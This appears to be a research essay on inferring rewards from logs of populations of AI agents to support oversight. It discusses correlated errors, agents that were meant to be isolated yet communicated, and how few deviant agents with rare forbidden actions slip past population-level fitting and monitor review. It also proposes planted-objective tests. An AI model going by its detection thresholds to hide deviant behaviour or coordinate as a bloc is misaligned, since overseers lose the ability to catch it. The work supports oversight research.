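Most inference methods need sequences of states and actions from individual agents, and companies that run AI agents have many such sequences. Anthropic passes every agent action through a monitor before execution, and Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If those decisions all came from the platform with 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. Outside researchers have smaller collections. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one with 25,000 trajectories from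 nine models on nine benchmarks.

The logs can also contain everything the model read before it chose, so the observer may know an agent's state much better than a driver's or a firm's. But a state made of thousands of words almost never occurs twice, so the observer has to reduce it to a few features before estimating a policy. The result depends on which features the observer chooses.

Li and Bye count one continuously running session as an agent, so an agent's record ends with its session. The combination of a model, its instructions and any stored notes can outlast a session, so an observer who needs long histories has to pool sessions that share that combination.

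The biggest advantage of AI agents over human populations is that an observer can run the same agents again under other conditions. The observer could take single copies of the model, tell them that 30% or 90% of agents are at site A, and record their choices. In the two-site game with v = 1.605 and c = 2, the copies would choose A with probability 0.73 when told 30% and 0.45 when told 90%. With 1,000 choices at each level, the standard error of c is about 0.16. The subsidy of 0.5 gave a standard error of about 0.5 from ten times as many choices, and it required moving the whole population.

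This procedure would give the reward for crowds that never occurred, which ordinary observation cannot do. But it measures the model's response to a description of a crowd, which may differ from its response to a real one.

### Is there a crowd to respond to?

In a mean-field game, each agent's rewards or transitions depend on the other agents. Thousands of coding agents that work on separate projects may not affect one another at all. If they don't, the mean field does not appear in the reward function, and an observer can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

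*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the mean-field approach requires large populations of identical, anonymous agents that interact through aggregate quantities. AI agents that share computing equipment could meet this condition. Suppose each agent sends its jobs to one of two clusters, A or B, and A is faster when empty but slows down as more agents use it. The waiting time at each cluster depends only on how many jobs are there, so this is the two-site game.

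Social platforms are a harder case. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, though not all of them may be active. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds clear differences between the network of interactions and randomised versions of it. Highly connected agents mostly interact with less connected ones.

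Attention is also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. An agent's experience there depends on a small number of posts rather than on the average agent. A modeller could treat the popular posts as a public signal, but their authors would still have more individual influence than a mean-field game allows.

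It is also unclear how much the agents on Moltbook react to one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that their activity is either largely a thin imitation of human online behaviour, without sustained exchange, or a form of social behaviour very unlike ours. If it is only imitation, the records contain no strategic interaction from which to infer a reward.

### Thousands of agents, one developer

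Mean-field games, including the one in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, assume that one agent changing its policy does not affect the population flow. But a developer who updates a model changes every copy's policy at once.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) therefore treats the language models as the players and the people or programs they guide as roles. In one example, three models guide ten roles, split five, four and one, and a group of exactly four matching choices wins. The model with four roles does best per role. The model with five can also form a winning group, but it has to divide the proceeds among five roles.

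In the two-site game, suppose one developer runs half of all agents and has trained them to maximise their average reward plus entropy as a fleet, while the other half are selfish. With v = 1.605 and c = 2, 50% of the fleet and 62% of the others choose A, which is 56% of all agents. An observer who treats the fleet's members as selfish individuals infers c = 2.9 for them instead of 2, because they avoid crowding each other.

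Even with shared weights, the copies learn to act like selfish agents, rather than cooperate in this way, if the developer scores each copy on its own result while the rest of the population stays fixed. The observer therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the copies' behaviour may not reveal.

### One model, many instructions

Copies of one model resemble the theory's identical agents, but their users give them different tasks. Anthropic sorts sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into nine kinds of work, including building something new, fixing something broken and directing other agents. Anthropic also built a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that run on a different model.

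Instructions can even give agents opposed objectives. Wroblewski's *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026) reports that one developer pairs an agent that interviews the user and writes a specification with another that only criticises it. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers told some agents in a betting market to bet against the truth, and these agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest agents.

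Treating each agent's instructions as part of its state makes the agents formally identical again. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar in simulations of how people respond to news. The simulated people share one language model as their policy and behave differently because each has a different written profile. But if the reward function can depend on the instructions without restriction, it amounts to a separate reward function for each set of instructions, and the observer cannot use what they learn about one to infer another unless they make further assumptions.

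The company that runs the agents has an advantage over someone who studies people because it can read the agents' instructions. It can use them to label each agent's type and infer a separate reward for each type, even though all types interact in the same population. These labels are imperfect because two agents with the same instructions may read different documents during their sessions and end up pursuing different things.

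### Copies that make the same mistakes

In an infinite population of independent agents, individual randomness averages out, so the mean field is predictable. Copies of one model may instead err together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the correlation between the errors of two agents with the same model was 0.679 over 50 questions. For N agents with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the equivalent number of independent agents is

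N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5 here, so adding thousands of copies would hardly help. A market of ten honest agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error was 5.2 percentage points, so the market may not really have been worse, but there is no sign that it was better.

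The next table applies the same formula to 30,000 agents in the two-site game, where each chooses A with probability 0.6. The third column shows how much the share of agents at A typically fluctuates from one round to the next.

| Correlation between two agents' choices | Equivalent number of independent agents | Fluctuation in the share at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 968 | 0.016 |
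| 0.01 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.155 |
| 0.679 | 1.5 | 0.404 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents is hard to notice in a small sample, but it makes the average behaviour of 30,000 agents fluctuate as much as that of 100 independent agents. One round of observations then estimates c with a standard error of about 0.5, and recording more agents barely reduces it.

Mixing models from different companies only partly reduces the problem. The betting study found a correlation of 0.396 between agents with different models, so ten of them are equivalent to 2.2 independent agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

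These correlations need not carry over to a game such as the choice between two clusters. They also depend on how independence is defined, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues. If forecasters have a 10% chance of error on half the questions in a test and a 50% chance on the other half, their errors will have a correlation of 0.19 across the test even if they err independently on each question, because they all do worse on the harder half. For the mean field, the relevant correlation is the one that remains between agents in the same state who face the same crowd.

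A mean-field model can treat shared errors that vary from round to round as common noise, and the observer can average over many rounds. Shared errors that persist are more troublesome because the observer can mistake them for preferences. If every copy perceives the crowd at A as half its real size, 71% of them choose A, and an observer who knows v infers c = 1, even though the agents' dislike of crowding is unchanged at c = 2. More rounds would not correct this mistake, but asking single copies to estimate the crowd might.

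### Agents that communicate

In the standard model, agents do not exchange messages. But in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated did, according to a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026). An observer therefore cannot assume that agents are independent just because their designers intended them to be.

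Deployed agents are often meant to communicate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a research problem and shared their findings in a forum. Agents that pool results to solve one problem resemble the cooperative population that maximises average reward rather than a population of selfish agents.

A board that everyone reads is easier to handle, because the observer can add its contents to the state as a public signal. Private messages are harder because they let a group act as a bloc. If 4% of the agents in the two-site game agreed to move from B to A together, the share at A would rise by 0.04 before the others reacted. That is about 14 times the share's typical fluctuation with 30,000 independent agents. The bloc's effect is therefore not negligible, even though each member's effect is.

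### Do language models choose best responses?

The most detailed evidence comes from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They paired agents at random, usually from a population of 24 copies of one model, and asked each to choose a name from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They prompted each agent with its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points, but did not tell it that it belonged to a population.

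Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a common name, three of them within 15 rounds. Repeated runs of the same population, up to 40 for each model, ended with different names, though some names won much more often than others. The population therefore has many equilibria under one reward function.

Ashery and colleagues recorded how a copy of Llama-3.1-70B chose between two names, Q and M, after each possible history. Its choices were asymmetric even though the payoffs are the same for both names. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848. After the same history with every Q and M exchanged, it chose Q with probability 0.451. If the names made no difference to the agent, the two probabilities would be equal.

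An observer who applied the logistic rule to these two figures would infer from the difference between them a preference for M worth 0.96 units of reward. But on its first move the same model chose M with probability 0.508, which implies a preference of only 0.03, so a fixed preference for the letter M can't explain both results.

Part of the asymmetry could be a sensible reaction to the crowd, since 56% of choices at the third encounter were M. But agents that had played M twice, against partners who played M and then Q, switched to Q 84% of the time, even though Q earned about 19 points less on average than M against a random partner at that stage. These agents seem to have followed the rule of thumb of copying their partner after a mismatch.

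The agents saw only their own encounters, so they could not have known the crowd's choices. The prompt also asked the model to predict a player's next move, as if it were an outside observer. The experiment therefore shows that language models with little information do not reach the best response to the mean field, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can look up how busy a cluster is. Ashery and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

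The entropy-regularised equilibrium allows for mistakes, but it assumes that agents make them less often the more reward they lose by them. This need not hold for agents that follow a rule of thumb.

### Models that change before the population settles

Developers also replace their models often. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose version numbers indicate a series of updates. A record that spans an update mixes two policies. The observer usually knows the date of the update and can split the record there, but each part then contains less data, and users may give a better model different tasks.

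A new model has also learned its policy in a different environment. Suppose a developer trains agents in a test environment where only 30% of the crowd is at A. The best response there is to choose A with probability 0.73, and the agents keep doing so after deployment because their weights no longer change. The share at A is then 0.73. An observer who assumes equilibrium and knows v infers c = 0.82 instead of the true value of 2, because the agents are still responding to the test crowd.

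Agents that can see the current crowd may adjust to it within a session. The observer can use the reruns described above to test whether a copy's choices change with the crowd it faces.

### No applications so far

No published study appears to have applied mean-field reward inference to deployed AI agents. In one of the most recent papers on the method, Alkır and colleagues tested it on simulated games about malware and market share.

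Two 2024 papers apply inverse reinforcement learning to single language models, not to populations of them. *Insights from the Inverse* tries to reconstruct the reward that a model's training instilled in it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the technique for training rather than oversight. They infer a reward from example texts and then optimise whole sequences for that reward, whereas the usual method trains a model to predict one word fragment at a time.

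*LLM Active Alignment* (2026) studies the forward problem, deriving the Nash equilibria of a community of language models rather than inferring a reward from their behaviour. In some equilibria, every model ignores the opinions of certain groups of people, regardless of how each model was aligned individually. An overseer who inspected the models one at a time could miss this.

The work by Mi and colleagues comes closest to a mean-field model of language-model agents. Their mean field is a written summary of what the population has done so far. One language model writes the summary, a second uses it and a personal profile to write each person's next post, and the first then updates the summary. The researchers tune the summary to keep what helps predict the next posts and discard the rest.

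They tested the method on about 4,500 events from the Chinese social network Weibo. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and real response distributions was 47% lower than with methods that lacked a mean field. A third language model classified both the real and the simulated posts, so the result depends partly on its classifications. The result suggests that a short summary can stand in for thousands of individual interactions, at least on a social network. But the data come from people, and the method copies their behaviour without inferring a reward that would explain it. The written summary also doesn't follow the population update equation, so the theorems about mean-field equilibria don't cover the method.

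### What an overseer could learn

If agents do share a resource, a fitted reward could show how their preferences change after an update. Suppose the share of jobs at cluster A rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when a new model replaces the old one. The log-odds of choosing A rise by 0.21. If c is still 2, v must have risen by 0.31, because the extra crowding at A offsets part of the increase. Someone who looked only at the shares would underestimate how much the new model prefers A.

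With 30,000 independent agents, the overseer could detect this shift from one round before the update and one after it. If the correlation between agents is 0.01, the overseer needs about eight rounds before and eight after, and the shared errors must differ from round to round.

A change in what users ask for could produce the same shift. To rule this out, the overseer can give the old and new models the same stored tasks and tell both that 60% of agents are at A. Any difference in their choices then comes from the model, though it may reflect a change in carelessness or in beliefs about the clusters rather than in preferences.

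The other use is to predict how the population will respond to a new incentive, such as a charge for cluster A. The overseer can apply the charge to a small test group, as before, and then use the fitted reward to predict the effect on everyone. For AI agents, the charge is only a number in their instructions or budget. If they ignore it, the forecast will be wrong, even if the overseer has correctly measured their response to waiting times.

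### One deviant agent in a hundred

A representative reward is a poor way to find a small group with a different aim. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 agents in the two-site game always choose A, however crowded it is, and the rest follow the logistic rule with v = 1.605 and c = 2. The share at A rises from 0.600 to 0.603, which is no more than its normal fluctuation. The rise is small partly because some of the other agents leave A as it becomes more crowded. An observer who knows v and fits one reward to the whole population infers c = 1.97.

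Averaging over more rounds helps only if the observer knows the normal share very precisely. With a known normal share, about five rounds would make the difference visible if the agents were independent, but it would take about 1,400 rounds if the correlation between agents were 0.01.

Individual records reveal such agents much faster. After ten choices, all 300 deviants and about 180 ordinary agents have chosen A every time. After 20 choices, only about one ordinary agent has done so.

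An aim that rarely affects behaviour is harder to find. Suppose ordinary agents take a forbidden action by mistake once in 10,000 decisions, while the deviants take it once in 1,000 and otherwise behave normally. The deviants then make the action 9% more common across the whole population. Under the logistic rule, its fitted reward relative to the normal action rises from −9.21 to −9.12, which the overseer would probably dismiss as noise.

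Individual records are also less useful now. After 1,000 decisions, or about 22 hours at one every 80 seconds, 63% of the deviants have taken the action at least once, compared with 9.5% of the others. The overseer could list the roughly 3,000 agents that have taken it, and 6% of them would be deviants. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which examines records after the event, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers. If reviewers looked at 50 agents drawn at random from the overseer's list, they would find about three deviants.

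The search becomes easy again if the deviant agents share something the overseer can see. For example, if all 300 run under the same user's instructions, their pooled records contain about 300 forbidden actions, where 30 would be normal.

A small group can also change what the others do. In the version of the two-site game where agents like company, with v = −3 and c = −6, the population may settle with 7% at A. If 1% of agents always choose A, the share at A rises only to about 9%. If 9% of agents always choose A, this equilibrium disappears and most of the population moves to A.

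Ashery and colleagues measured such tipping points in their naming game by adding committed agents, which always used a different name from the rest. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 67% with one model to 2% with another. The second population had 48 members, so one committed agent was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions. An overseer who fitted a reward after the change would infer that all the agents had come to prefer the new name.

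### Testing the method with planted objectives

Before relying on inferred rewards, an overseer could check the method on populations whose objectives are known because someone planted them. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI agents. It might go as follows:

1. One team builds several populations that choose between two simulated clusters. In some populations crowding matters, and in others it doesn't. In some all agents have the same objective, and in others there are two types. Some also contain 1% of deviants.
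2. A second team receives only the logs. It infers the rewards, names the agents it suspects, and predicts what will happen if A becomes more expensive or half the agents leave.
3. The first team makes those changes and compares the results with the predictions.

The combinations in the first step are necessary because differences between agents can look like a dislike of crowds. A method that reports a crowding cost in the populations without crowding has failed, even if it forecasts the price change accurately. This failure would become apparent when half the agents left.

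The team that plants the objectives should keep the instructions out of the logs so that the analysts can't read them. It could also train the deviant aim into some copies of the model. With either approach, the agents may not pursue the objectives they were given. Ashery and colleagues told their agents to maximise points, but the agents' choices still depended on irrelevant labels. If the analysts then inferred the wrong reward, it would be unclear whether the method had failed or the agents had not pursued their objectives. The first populations should therefore consist of simple programs that follow the logistic rule exactly, and a method should be tried on language models only if it succeeds with these programs.

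The test also needs about 100 deviants to measure the detection rate to within ten percentage points. A population of 1,000 contains only ten, so this takes ten such populations. False alarms matter just as much, because a method that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary agents would produce about as many false alarms as there are deviants.

The analysts should compare their forecasts with those of a copied policy, and their list of suspects with a simple count of unusual actions in each record. If the simpler methods do as well, the overseer doesn't need the reward function. The test should also vary how often the planted aim affects behaviour, from every decision to one in 1,000, because finding agents that always choose A is weak evidence that the analysts can find agents that almost never deviate.
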